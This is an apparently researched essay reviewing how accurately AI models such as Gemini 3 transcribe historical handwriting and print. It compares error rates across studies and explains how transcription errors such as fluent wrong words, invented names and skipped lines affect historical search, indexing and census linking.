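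The reference transcription is another source of uncertainty. The team made it by correcting and proofreading a Transkribus draft, and the 2024 paper gives no figure for agreement between independent readers. Any mistakes left from the draft would have helped Transkribus's score, so Gemini's lead over Transkribus is probably real and may be understated. Gemini 3's absolute error rate is less certain. If 0.5% of the reference's characters were wrong, its true strict CER could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 2.2%. The team keeps the pages private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outside experts from checking the reference.

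In a direct test, at least two experts who did not help make the reference would transcribe the fifty pages from scratch, following the same instructions as the models. Yang's three experts did something similar with Lin Yutang's notebooks and had CERs between 2.14% and 4.11%. Gemini 3's strict score is lower than all of these, but the notebooks mix Chinese and English and may be harder to transcribe than the fur-trade papers. Gemini 3 is probably at least as accurate as a student or hired typist who transcribes such English pages in a single pass. It is still unknown whether the model matches an experienced archivist who has time to proofread.

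### The dispute over whether the problem is solved

A week after Google released Gemini 3, the historian Dan Cohen made an even broader claim in the subtitle of *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition* (2025), that "one of the hardest problems in digital humanities has finally been solved". He had tried the model on three letters, including one that George Boole wrote to his sister from Cork in December 1850, and described two of the transcriptions as perfect.

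Chagué checked them and found errors in both. In the Boole letter, Gemini transcribed "occasionally by" where Chagué thinks Boole had split a single word with a hyphen. Gemini's output included a note that the handwriting was hard to read at this point, but the alternative it gave, "occasionally try", was also wrong on Chagué's reading. In the second letter, Gemini marked "transmitted" as crossed out when it wasn't, and added that the writer had probably meant to replace the word and forgotten. A reader without the image would have no reason to doubt this.

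The third letter was much harder to read because the writer had turned the sheet sideways and written across the existing lines. Gemini transcribed a few lines and marked the rest as illegible. Cohen praised it for admitting this. Chagué objected that the same model had just given false readings of two easier letters, so its response here was not evidence of honesty. She suspects that the model stops transcribing only when its uncertainty is very high and otherwise produces plausible text. This is a guess about how Gemini works, but it fits the results for all three letters.

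Chagué also objected that the three letters chosen could not support a claim about handwriting in general. All were in English, from the first half of the nineteenth century, and by people whose biographies or letters scholars had already published. The archive that holds the Boole letter describes its contents online, including Boole's piano playing and his annoyance at a book dedication. If that description was in Gemini's training data, it could have helped the model guess difficult words.

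She also disputed Cohen's statement that the best specialised software struggles to reach 80% accuracy. In her check of the Boole pages, Transkribus got about 95% of characters and 88% of words right. Some of its mistakes were understandable, such as reading "All" as "Ale", because the second l in Boole's double l looks like a small e. Cohen's figure has some support, however, since Transkribus got 80.3% of words right on Humphries and Leddy's fifty pages by the strict count. Cohen's comparison left out that Transkribus does better on most collections after training on the writer's hand.

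Chagué was right that the transcriptions weren't perfect, but one that gets only one or two words wrong in a letter is still excellent, and her examples don't show that Gemini's error rate is high. Her point about the sample is more serious. Humphries and Leddy's test, which she had not yet read, partly answers it, because their pages were unpublished and came from 33 writers. But those pages were also in English and from a similar period, so the test doesn't answer the rest of her point.

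Other readers were more impressed than Chagué. The blog post *AI and Handwriting Recognition*, whose author claims to be a "card-carrying AI hater", presents Cohen's experiment as a case where AI is useful. Cohen's practical conclusion was more modest than the subtitle. He thought tools like Gemini should now make most digitised handwriting searchable and readable. The evidence for this is strong for clear English hands of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, since a search can succeed at error rates far above Gemini 3's.

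### Harder scripts and less familiar languages

Specialists in handwriting recognition still consider the transcription of much historical material an unsolved problem. *METATR* (2026), a benchmark meant to help people choose software, covers many languages, scripts and types of document. It reports that accuracy on standard tests with clean images now exceeds 99%, but warns that such scores don't reliably carry over to varied historical documents. The 2026 International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition included a competition on recognising medieval handwriting in several languages, cited in *A Free Lunch?* (2026), a paper on adapting recognisers to historical text.

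Accuracy can vary widely even within a single letter. *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR* describes a trial of Gemini 3 Pro by someone who had confirmed its skill with English but could not read Yiddish in Hebrew letters. A scholar of Yiddish supplied the reference for a letter from the 1940s. On the first five lines, which the tester had used to refine the instructions, Gemini's CER ranged from 0% to 17%. On the next four, where the letter began to describe a locksmith's workshop, Gemini replaced the technical terms with more common words, and its output bore little relation to the text. A test that stopped after five lines would have missed this problem. The results improved when the tester told Gemini what the letter was about, but someone who can't read a letter usually can't supply this information.

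ATHAAR lets researchers compare a machine's errors on medieval Arabic with a measured level of human disagreement. El Jamiy and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, on images of single lines. They ran each test with and without first showing the model three example lines and their transcriptions, and averaged the results over three runs. The CER ranged from 16.3% to 21.7%, and more than half of all words contained an error. The examples lowered the CER from 21.7% to 20.4% for treatises other than the project's main one, and made no difference for different chapters of the main treatise.

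The project's two specialists had differed by only 2.6%. Their task was easier in some respects, because they read whole pages and had a scholarly edition of the chapter, while Gemini was given one line at a time. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because the specialists' figure compares two readers and Gemini's compares its output with the reference. Neither difference clearly explains a gap this large. Uncertainty in the reference can't explain it, because even if 2.6% of the reference were wrong, Gemini's true CER would be at least about 14%. A larger model reading whole pages might narrow the gap, but the test doesn't show by how much.

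Specialised training did not help here either. CHURRO, which Semnani's team built for historical documents, had done better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the team's own dataset, but its CER on ATHAAR was never below 59%. In one test its output was so long that the rate reached 120%. Qari-OCR, a model trained for Arabic, did even worse in most tests. A model that leads on one collection can therefore fail badly on another, even within the field it was designed for.

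### Medieval English court records

A recogniser trained on another kind of medieval manuscript, the rolls of the English royal courts, did far better on them than a general model. The rolls fill about eleven million digitised images, but only a few dozen scholars can make full use of them. The clerks wrote in Latin and abbreviated around half the words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, transcribed 4,029 lines from 193 cases, mostly dating from 1272 to 1461. They trained the recogniser on about nine-tenths of the lines and tested it on the other 427, from twenty cases.

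| System | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing recogniser for medieval hands | 29% | 60% |
| The team's recogniser | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| With a statistical model of word pairs | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| With further correction by Gemini 3 Pro | 3.8% | 11.9% |

Gemini made these corrections without access to the manuscript, using only the recogniser's text and an instruction to fix obvious mistakes. Court records repeat the same formulas, so a model that handles legal Latin well can often work out what a garbled word should be. In a case outside the test set, for example, Gemini changed the meaningless "peris" to "provisum" (provided), which is what the clerk wrote. In the test set, it lowered the WER in nineteen of the twenty cases and raised it in one. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless advise readers to keep the uncorrected version at hand, because some of Gemini's remaining errors look like good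 Latin.

Gemini 3 Pro did badly when the team asked it to transcribe the images on its own. In nine of the twenty cases it produced lines that were nowhere in the manuscript, and in two it produced nothing. In the other nine, its WER ranged from 20% to 94%, always worse than the trained recogniser's output after Gemini had corrected it. The instructions to give a best guess and not to mark doubtful words may have made this worse. Other companies' models did no better in the team's trials in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the task, and Grok 4.1 invented a transcription. GPT 5.1 refused the longer cases and invented text for shorter passages.

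The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini. The recogniser was trained on thousands of lines transcribed by the same people who made the test reference, so its training included examples of how they expanded abbreviations. For some of the King's Bench cases, the training data may also have included the same clerk's handwriting. Differences in convention can't explain why Gemini invented lines, however.

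Two palaeographers who specialise in these records made the reference transcription and checked each other's work. The study doesn't report how often they disagreed, so there is no human error rate to compare with the machine's 11.9%. The two specialists needed at least an hour to transcribe a case of about fifteen lines, and another fifteen minutes to check it. A third member of the team, who had trained in palaeography but on other kinds of medieval text, could need several hours and repeated help from the other two. A test against "a trained medievalist" could therefore give very different results depending on who took part.

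A commenter on Humphries's Gemini 3 post made a similar point about machines. In the commenter's experience, Gemini did extremely well with clear handwriting in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and its success depended more on the difficulty of the hand than on the language. The Yiddish letter suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary matters too. Medieval records usually combine difficult handwriting with unfamiliar language, so tests on them can't easily separate their effects.

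### Trials by documentary editors

In American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?*, the editors of the Taylor and Fillmore letters describe testing Gemini 3 Pro on nineteenth-century American handwriting, similar to the material in Humphries and Leddy's test. They began with a letter chosen almost at random, which was fairly legible, and then tried a page by Thurlow Weed, a political organiser whose handwriting they consider horrendous. Gemini read nearly every word of Weed's page correctly and was more consistently accurate than the other models they tried.

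The editors didn't calculate an error rate, so their trial can't confirm Humphries's figures. The trial is still useful because the editors know these writers' hands well and looked for problems that matter in a published edition. Gemini often got punctuation and capitals wrong, seldom reproduced raised letters, and left out underlining. It also rarely marked a word as uncertain, which the editors do routinely. When they asked it about a word the author had written over another, it could not read the hidden word, misread the visible one, and then contradicted the editors' correct reading.

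Recent handwriting can still be hard for a model to read. In an example from the same article, two historians used a customised version of GPT-4o to transcribe a plantation's 1930s tourist register. The model misread 12% of the dates, 27% of the names and 36% of the places. A newer model would probably do better, since GPT-4o is much weaker than Gemini 3 on Humphries and Leddy's pages. But a register also has few full sentences, so a model has little context for guessing an unclear name.

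The editors decided that Gemini could write the first draft, especially of a long letter, as long as they kept every later round of proofreading. They expect it to save the first transcriber some time and eyestrain without speeding up the edition much, because each person must still compare the whole text with the manuscript. The decision is sensible for an edition that scholars may rely on for a century. A historian who only wants to find the letters that mention a presidential veto could reasonably use the draft without further proofreading, and accept that a search for "Vetos" will miss the letter in which Gemini wrote "Votes".

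## The kinds of error that remain when error rates are low

If a machine transcribes "Vetos" as "Votes", a reader can easily miss the error, because both are ordinary words that fit a sentence about presidents. If many of a transcription's errors are like this, it can mislead readers more than a transcription with a higher error rate.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four lines from a medieval English court roll. Their recogniser made ten errors in these lines. Gemini 3 Pro corrected the text without seeing the manuscript, and its version had four. The team's palaeographers sorted the errors by how much trouble they would cause. A misspelling that the reader can still understand is the least serious. A meaningless string of letters is worse, but it prompts the reader to check the manuscript. The most dangerous error is a wrong word that makes sense, because the reader has no reason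 to check it. Only one of the recogniser's ten errors was of this kind, compared with three of Gemini's four. Gemini dropped "totius" (whole) from a phrase about the kingdom, and changed "ea" to "eam" where the recogniser had been right and the manuscript is especially clear.

Four lines are too few to show how common the problem is, but the results for a second recogniser are consistent with it. The team also trained TrOCR, which includes a pre-trained language model. On the full test set, it got fewer words wrong than the first recogniser (16.3% against 17.8%) but more characters (6.9% against 6.0%). When TrOCR was wrong, it often wrote a different, grammatical Latin word instead of a nearly correct spelling. Gemini was less able to correct such errors, lowering the first recogniser's WER to 11.9% but TrOCR's only to 14.9%.

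Two other teams have examined machine errors closely, though neither worked mainly with handwriting. Gardella and colleagues compared 17 systems on their 175 mostly typewritten Uruguayan pages, which come from rough black-and-white microfilm scans. Vesalainen and colleagues compared TrOCR with the vision-language model Qwen on about 10,000 lines of historical English print, after training both on similar material. Both teams give examples of the most worrying errors but don't count them, so their studies are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The evidence from handwriting comes from smaller or less formal tests.

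### Why likely words replace rare ones

Suppose a worn line of print contains the old spelling "Antient". The marks fit "Antient" three times as well as "Ancient", but a model's training makes "Ancient" twenty times as probable before the marks are considered. Together these give odds of 20 to 3 in favour of the wrong spelling. If the print were clear enough to favour "Antient" by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 50 to 1 in favour of the right spelling. A vision-language model doesn't calculate these odds separately, but its training biases it in the same direction, and the resulting error looks right because it is a likely spelling.

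Studies of printed text broadly support this account. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that when vision-language models misread words in Arabic books, 44.5% of their wrong answers were real words, compared with 21.9% and 34.3% for two traditional recognisers. In Ancient Greek the figures were 27.2%, 17.1% and 21.2%. *LinguDistill* (2026) compares two versions of a small vision-language model, one trained to be better at language. The language-trained version failed on 11 of 50 images of meaningless text, compared with 4 for the other, and tended to turn non-words into real words. It also failed on 20 of 50 handwriting examples, 9 of which the other version read correctly.

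A fluent mistake doesn't prove that the model ignored the page, however. Karamolegkou's team tested this by comparing the probability that a model gave each piece of its output with and without the image. If the two are similar, the model would probably have written the same thing without the image. When the model olmOCR substituted a wrong Greek word for the right one, the wrong word depended less on the image than the model's small misreadings did, as the theory predicts. For the larger of two Qwen models, the wrong words depended more on the image than the small misreadings did. Weak ink can't fully explain the mistakes either, because most of the Uruguayan examples in which a model changed the meaning come from clearly legible places.

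A model that corrects a transcription without the image can rely only on its knowledge of likely text. This worked well for the court rolls, which repeat legal formulas. In the tests by Karamolegkou's team, this kind of correction improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but worsened that of six of the seven in Arabic. *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026) reports 168 improvements and 14 changes for the worse on one set of text lines. Its correcting model also changed the old German spelling "frey" (free) to "frei" and inserted the phrase "Zeit für mich" ("time for me") into a sentence about a death bell. The sentence appears to come from Goethe's *Faust*, where those words occur three lines later, so the model may have reproduced them from the play.

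### Corrected spelling and false archaic letters

According to *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, the model sometimes corrects the writer's misspellings but never misspells a word itself. These corrections are part of the 61% of Gemini 3's errors that move the text towards more probable wording.

Qwen did the same with eighteenth-century print, turning "Antient history" into "Ancient history" and "imploy" into "employ". Its CER was still lower than TrOCR's. TrOCR also changed some old forms, but mostly by splitting joined letters, so that "Cæsar" became "Caesar".

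The corrections are also inconsistent. In the Uruguayan documents, one model corrected the misspelling "avejas" (bees, properly "abejas") but left "permamentes" unchanged. A linguist could allow for a model that modernised every word, but can't tell which standard spellings in a partly corrected text are the writer's own.

*Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) reports that Claude, when used to digitise Estonian-German dictionaries from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, kept modernising historical forms despite explicit instructions not to. It also changed "walk", an old Estonian spelling of the word for lightning, to "wälk", apparently under the influence of modern usage or of German. In another entry it corrected a printer's error in the word for a silver chain. This impressed the researchers and would help someone looking up the word, but a historian of printing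 would lose evidence of the error.

A model can also make a text look older than it is. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the second half of the eighteenth century. Peter the Great had introduced a simpler typeface early in that century, and printers of such books had since dropped several medieval letters. Many of the models inserted these letters in their transcriptions. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen 2.5 rarely did.

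Models tended to insert the medieval letter ѧ in the endings of reflexive verbs, and ѡ in prepositions and prefixes. Books in Church Slavonic, the language of the Russian Church, use the letters in these positions, so the models seem to have applied Church Slavonic spelling to books that did not follow it. Levchenko suggests that the models were trained on a mixture of Russian texts without clear dates and learned to associate rare letters with old texts in general. This explanation is plausible but untested.

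The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. The basic version asked models to preserve the "Old Russian orthography", and "Old Russian" usually refers to the medieval language. A longer version, written in Russian, told models that the Church Slavonic letters were absent. It reduced several models' CERs by up to about two percentage points, but the paper doesn't report whether it reduced the false letters. The models in this test also made many other errors, and GPT-4o's CER was 9.2%. Still, someone who used GPT-4o's transcriptions to study when printers stopped using these letters could date the change decades too late.

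### Wrong words and names that fit

In the Helsinki comparison, Qwen changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning. It also turned "Groans of the Britains", the traditional name for a fifth-century appeal to Rome for help, into "Gentleman of the Britains". Other errors probably arose partly because Qwen received one line at a time. It read "tarded not the execution" as "seemed not the execution", and "ward to assert" as "used to assert". "Tarded" and "ward" look like the ends of words that the printer had split between two lines, such as "retarded" and "forward", so Qwen would not have seen the first halves. It might make fewer such errors on whole pages.

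TrOCR also produced real-word errors, and the overall shares don't clearly separate the two models. Vesalainen's team distinguishes them by how the errors arise and how they look to a reader. Once TrOCR lost track of its position in the text, it could garble the rest of a phrase, as when it turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards", which is obviously wrong. Qwen's errors were usually shorter and more believable.

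The Uruguayan study found substitutions that could do more damage, in which models replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, and left the grammar intact. The replacements usually looked somewhat like the originals, so they added little to the error rate. Surya, a model designed for reading documents, more often misread unclear Spanish words as English ones, which a Spanish speaker would notice at once.

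Gemini 3 made few errors of this sort on Humphries and Leddy's fifty pages. Humphries describes the genuine ones as "20 of 10,040", such as "in" for "on", "these" for "those" and "where" for "were". The post doesn't make clear what the 10,040 are. The figure is close to both the number of words on the pages and the number of wrong characters expected over ten runs. Such errors were rare on either reading, but they can still matter in a legal document, where "these lands" and "those lands" may be different places.

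Names and numbers made up another 6% of Gemini's errors. The strict WER implies about 440 wrong words on the fifty pages. If the 6% applies to wrong words, Gemini got about 26 names and numbers wrong, or roughly one for every two pages. That is few enough to search for letters on a topic, but too many to build a table of payments or a family tree.

People who check names face the same difficulty as the model, because context often can't settle the answer. Staff at the University of Nebraska's digital humanities centre (CDRH) informally tried three systems on a 1941 tree-planting form filled in by hand (*Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription*). Gemini 3 read a surname as "Brieglaff" instead of "Trieglaff", but the tester, who had little skill in reading handwriting, admitted that Gemini might be right. CHURRO, the model that Semnani and colleagues trained on historical documents,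 turned "Suso", the name of a medieval German mystic, into "Süss", which is a real surname. It also turned "Birgittiner", a member of the Bridgettine order, into the meaningless "Bisittiner". A German reader would question "Bisittiner" but could easily accept "Süss".

### Missing text and invented text

A model can leave out the beginning, middle or end of a page. In the Uruguayan study, some models also began well and then kept repeating the same few characters or words, often after a long row of dots. Failures like these explain the gap between Qwen 3.6's median CER of 1.72% and its mean of 11.17%. If nine-tenths of the pages had averaged 2%, the rest would have had to average about 94% to produce that mean. The older recogniser DocTR had a much worse median, 5.74%, but a slightly better mean, 10.23%.

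Anyone who opens the file will notice repeated text but may not notice a missing paragraph, particularly if the surrounding text still makes sense. A commenter on Humphries's post who regularly uses Gemini for handwriting reported that it can skip whole lines, a problem that Humphries's chart of errors does not include.

Some models also add text where there is nothing to read. Gardella's team told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Most of the vision-language models still produced plausible text for a badly damaged area with no recoverable words. Different models produced different words for the same area, which strongly suggests that the words didn't come from the image.

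The models also added names to lists that were fully legible. Human rights investigators use archives like this one to identify the dictatorship's victims, so an extra name could connect someone with events they had no part in. Another name is a plausible continuation of a list, so a model can easily generate one, and little in the surrounding text would make a reader doubt it.

Forms create similar expectations. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models trained to transcribe and standardise middle names on birth certificates could supply middle names for people who had none. On the Nebraska form, Microsoft's Copilot filled the space for a person's name with "Conservation Camp Forestry", while Claude gave the name as "Charles Darby Jeffry". Claude also replaced handwritten remarks that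 the ground preparation was good and the rows straight with an account of a crew digging holes ahead of the planters, which sounds like something a forestry inspector would write. The trial isn't a fair ranking of the three systems, because CDRH used whatever versions its staff had access to and gave the systems only the prompt "Transcribe this".

Semnani's team found the same behaviour in older handwriting. They examined 50 outputs from a small Qwen model with no special training on historical documents, and judged that 36% contained major hallucinations. Given an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, the model wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). It transcribed a nineteenth-century German letter about planning railway lines as a remark about the pleasant weather, repeated more than a dozen times.

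A printed example from the same study is less obviously wrong. The front page of the *Birmingham Daily Post* for Christmas Day 1857 carried a report from India and, in another column, one about the Queen travelling with the Princess Royal. The model combined them into a report that the Queen was leaving for Calcutta with the "Prince Royal" to visit the army. A reader who didn't know that Queen Victoria never went to India might find this believable, since the Indian Rebellion was then under way.

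After training on historical documents, the same model, now called CHURRO, produced no hallucinations in the 50 outputs the team checked. But El Jamiy and colleagues found that specially trained models, including CHURRO, struggled to transcribe lines from medieval Arabic manuscripts without inventing or omitting words.

### How human slips differ

Most typists' errors come from hitting the wrong key. According to Humphries, psychologists think the rest come from the typist's inner voice, which leads people to substitute a similar sound or put letters in the wrong order. A spellchecker would find many of these mistakes, such as "Brtabt", but almost none of Gemini's, because Gemini's wrong words are nearly always spelled correctly.

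The contrast between human and machine errors is weaker for numbers. A spellchecker would not catch the digits that the students swapped in German patent numbers, and the students also skipped entries, as machines do. People also misread difficult handwriting, a problem that typists copying clear print don't have. Nicholson read the curse tablet upside down and produced a fluent but entirely false reading.

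Wrong transcriptions now read smoothly more often than they used to. A student who can't read a word will often leave a gap or type something odd, and an editor learns to check those places. Gemini can write an equally fluent sentence whether the word was clear or barely visible, so a proofreader who looks only for awkward passages will miss its worst mistakes.

### Ranking errors by visibility and harm

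The palaeographers' three categories cover wrong words but not missing or invented passages. The table extends their ranking to the other errors, with the most dangerous for a historian at the bottom.

| Error | Example | Would a reader notice? | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | The weather sentence, a dozen times | At once | Little, though it may replace real text |
| Garbled word | "Brtabt" for "Bryant" | Usually | Small if the reader checks the image |
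| Changed spelling or letters | "Ancient" for "Antient" | Seldom | Small for most historians, large for linguists |
| Missing line or passage | A line that Gemini skips | Only if the sense breaks | Anything from none to very large |
| Wrong word that fits | "merely" for "rigorously" | Seldom | Can reverse a statement |
| Wrong name or number | 1765 for 1766 | Hardly ever | Links a fact to the wrong person or year |
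| Invented text that fits | An extra name in a list | Hardly ever | Creates evidence that never existed |

How serious each kind of error is depends partly on what the transcription is for. A historian of spelling would rank changed spellings among the worst errors, while someone who only wants to search for a surname might worry most about missing lines. Invented text also varies in how much harm it does. "Conservation Camp Forestry" is harmless as a person's name because nobody will believe it, but a wrong digit in a date can go unnoticed for years.

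On Humphries and Leddy's pages, Gemini's most common errors were among the less harmful ones. Humphries considers 76% of all its errors unimportant for practical purposes, because they involve punctuation, capitals, formatting, or text that was ambiguous or illegible. The last category is doubtful, because where a word is illegible, a gap would serve the reader better than a word supplied by the model. But most historians would agree that comma errors are unimportant, and it is a real advantage that so few of the model's errors concern names and numbers.

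### Whether invented text has nearly disappeared

Humphries reports that Gemini 3 produced no hallucinations on the fifty English pages, but other studies from late 2025 and 2026 still found them. Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define hallucination. Humphries defines it as additions or replacements that don't derive from the text, and treats "those" for "these" as a spelling error. Gardella's team counts any plausible wording that the image contradicts or doesn't support, but not simple confusions between similar letters. Under that definition, some of Gemini's wrong words might count as hallucinations.

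The models differ too. The Uruguayan archive's privacy rules limited Gardella's team to models it could run on its own computers, which excluded Gemini 3. The model that wrote about the German weather was small and already old by the standards of 2026. These studies don't contradict Humphries's result for a much stronger model, but they still matter to archives with sensitive records, which may be unable to send their pages to Google.

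The errors on the court rolls are harder to dismiss, because the model was Gemini 3 Pro itself, and it invented lines in nine of twenty cases. The instruction to guess doesn't easily explain this, because Humphries and Leddy didn't ask Gemini to mark doubtful words either, and it invented nothing on their pages. The results probably differ because Gemini could read nearly everything on the English pages and much less on the heavily abbreviated rolls.

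Fifty pages are also too few to rule out a rare problem, however many times Gemini transcribes them. Even if Gemini invented text on one page in twenty, a sample of fifty would contain no such page about 8% of the time.

We can therefore reasonably expect the best models to invent little text when they transcribe clear English hands of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but not on every page of such a collection. A bundle of clear letters can include one with water damage or a list of unfamiliar names, and a low error rate for the bundle is weak evidence that a model won't invent text there.

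## What transcription errors do to historical research

Historians usually search a large transcription, index the names in it, match people between records or count things, rather than read it from beginning to end. An error that ruins one of these uses may not affect another.

Suppose a historian searches for a seven-letter surname. If every character has the same chance *c* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the surname is transcribed correctly with probability (1 − *c*)⁷. That is 93% at a CER of 1% and 70% at 5%. For a first name and surname totalling fourteen letters, the probability at 5% falls to 49%. If a document mentions the seven-letter surname three times, the chance that at least one mention is correct is 97% at the same error rate, but a census or tax list normally gives each name once.

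Real errors, however, cluster in rare names, bad handwriting and damaged pages instead of occurring independently. This clustering can bias a result that evenly spread errors would mostly blur. Imagine a collection with the same average CER of 5%, in which nine-tenths of the records have a CER of 1% and the rest have 41%. About 84% of seven-letter surnames are transcribed correctly, compared with 70% when errors are independent, but in the worst tenth of the records only 2 or 3% are. If those records mostly concern immigrants whose names the transcriber had never seen, a historian who searches for them will find almost nobody and may conclude that they weren't there.

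### How many errors different uses tolerate

Papyrologists have published less than a tenth of the million or more papyrus fragments in large collections, so even a poor machine transcription of the rest could be useful. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) tried to find out how inaccurate a transcription could be and still be useful. They took published Greek texts, removed everything the editors had added, and scattered errors through them at exact rates from 1% to 50%. They then used programs trained on clean text to sort, date and search the damaged versions.

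The first column of figures shows the highest CER at which the programs reliably performed 90% as well as they did on clean text. The other columns show how much of its clean-text performance one program for each task kept on the output of a real recogniser, Anagnostes.

| Task | CER tolerated, scattered errors | Performance kept, real CER of 10–20% | Performance kept, real CER of 20–50% |
|---|---|---|---|
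| Telling documents from literature | 20% | 98% | 94% |
| Identifying the type of document | 7.5% | 99% | 93% |
| Searching, with ranked results | 5% | 84% | 62% |
| Dating | 3% | 83% | 51% |

Documents can be told apart from literature despite so many errors because their vocabulary differs throughout the text. Length also matters, because at a CER of 20% a text of 500 letters still has about 250 intact three-letter sequences, five times as many as a perfect transcription of a 50-letter scrap. Even with perfect transcriptions, the best program dated a third of documents to the wrong century.

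Repushko and Chepel found that real transcription errors did less harm than the same number of scattered ones. They compared Anagnostes' output for 220 papyri with artificial versions in which the errors were scattered. A program that identifies types of document scored 0.86 out of 1 on the clean text, 0.82 on the real output and 0.50 on the artificial versions. Three-quarters of the errors in the real output were next to another error, which left more of the text intact. About 60% of four-letter sequences survived, compared with 37% when the errors were scattered. The formula for independent errors also gives 37% at the median CER of 22%.

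This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sort a large collection, but the real test was somewhat easier than normal use. It left out lines that Anagnostes had missed or read too badly to match with the edition, typically 11% of a papyrus. Published papyri are also often better preserved than unpublished ones. And Repushko and Chepel, who built Anagnostes, ran it without a language model, which made it less prone to replacing a difficult word with a more probable one.

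### Searching for words and names

Transkribus advises that even a CER of 10 to 15% is good enough for searching, and *REE-HDSC* (2024), a report on civil records from Suriname and Curaçao, cites a similar view. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the query and the search method. If errors are independent, a seven-letter surname is transcribed correctly 48% of the time at a CER of 10%, so an exact search would miss about half the people with that name.

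In the papyrus experiment, queries of ten to twelve letters tolerated a CER of 20%, but queries of three to six letters tolerated only 3%. A longer query is more likely to contain an error, but a search that ranks approximate matches can still find it, because few other passages resemble a twelve-letter phrase with two letters wrong. A four-letter word with one letter wrong may resemble a dozen others.

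Exact search fails in a more predictable way. At a CER of 20%, 84% of the matches it found in the papyri were correct, but it missed many other occurrences. A historian can therefore trust most of the matches but can't treat an empty result as evidence that a name is absent.

Rechtsprechung im Ostseeraum (2019), a University of Greifswald project, suggests using the WER to predict how often a search will succeed. The WER is usually three to four times the CER, so at a CER of 5% a search should find about 80 to 85% of the occurrences of a word. But the WER is an average over all words, including many that nobody searches for. *Au-delà du CER et du WER* (Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues) reports that about 80% of queries in Gallica, the French national library's digital collection, contain the name of a person, place or organisation. If a recogniser does worse on names than on ordinary words, searches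 will succeed less often than its WER predicts.

Jaud and colleagues tested how much names matter in searches by running 400 queries on about 40,000 documents. They added errors only to the names, only to the other words, or to both. Even slight damage to names made the results significantly worse, including where the overall error rates did not change. The documents were in modern English and the errors imitated those of software that reads print, such as "Par1s" for "Paris", so the size of the effect may differ for manuscripts. Errors in names should still matter more than errors in words like "the", which rarely stop anyone from finding a document.

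### Indexing names

Programs that extract names from a transcription are also more sensitive to errors in the names than to errors in other words. Jaud's team measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of names a program finds with the share of its finds that are correct. ACE, one of the best programs, scored 0.95 on clean English news reports. Its score fell to 0.83 when every name had one wrong character, but only to 0.90 when every word except the names had one. The second text contained many more errors, since most words aren't names. With up to five wrong characters per affected word, the scores were 0.54 and 0.89.

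These scores can still make an index look better than it is. In the experiment, a program got full credit for marking "Par1s" as a place, although anyone looking up "Paris" in the index would miss the entry. Living with Machines' *The impact of OCR on downstream Natural Language Processing tasks (tl;dr)* suggests that extraction programs may handle errors in people's names better than errors in dates, because a misspelled name can still look like a name. If a vision-language model changes one surname into another, the program will probably still find the name and get the same score, even though the index now lists the wrong person.

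Luthra and colleagues wanted to improve on a nineteenth-century index of about 10,000 Dutch East India Company wills. They report that it lists only the European men who made the wills, and leaves out the wives who co-signed many of them and the local and enslaved people who appear as heirs, debtors or property.

A machine index could include everyone, provided that their names are transcribed correctly. In one will, the testator frees two enslaved people who appear in the transcription as "Poedak van Mangerijen" and "Bermoela van balij". A recogniser trained mainly on Dutch names could well make more errors in names like these, and the new index would then be least reliable for the people the old one left out. Even the familiar surname in this will is transcribed inconsistently, as "Domingo" for the testator and "Ddomingo" for his adopted son, so a simple index would list them as two families.

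### One census transcribed twice

Economic historians follow people from one census to the next to study migration, or how closely sons' incomes resemble their fathers'. Old US censuses contain no identity numbers, so researchers match people by name, age and birthplace. Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, describe Paul Coulter, a three-year-old from Kansas in Iowa's 1915 census. The 1940 census lists a Paul Coater, aged 28, and a Paul Courter, aged 29, both born in Kansas. A person linking the records by hand chose Coater, while a program chose Courter. The available records don't show which match was right, and a single misread letter could have caused the ambiguity.

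The genealogy organisations FamilySearch and Ancestry each transcribed the 1940 census. Since every person has a page and line number, Abramitzky's team could compare the two versions person by person. First names differed in 7 to 14% of records and surnames in 17 to 32%. Differences were more common for people born in Italy, probably because many of the transcribers spoke English. Ages differed in at most 2% of records.

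Surnames have more characters than ages, which explains only part of the gap. If surnames average seven letters and the differences are independent, the transcribers disagreed about roughly 3 to 5% of letters, compared with about 1% of digits.

Abramitzky and colleagues then used the linking programs to match two transcriptions of the 1940 census. The programs linked between 43% and 67% of people, and 98 to 100% of these links were correct. About 55% of the failures happened because people shared common names, such as John Smith, and the other 45% because the transcriptions differed. Transcription differences therefore prevented links for roughly 15 to 25% of people in the census. Linking censuses from different years is harder because people die, emigrate or report a different age.

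Ghosh, Hwang and Squires (2022), in *Links and legibility*, used the same two transcriptions to measure the effect of bad handwriting. They could match 93% of the 132 million people in the census between the versions, and 72% of those matched had identical first names and surnames in both. Agreement depended heavily on the census taker, ranging from fewer than half of the names in the least legible tenth of districts to almost 90% in the most legible tenth.

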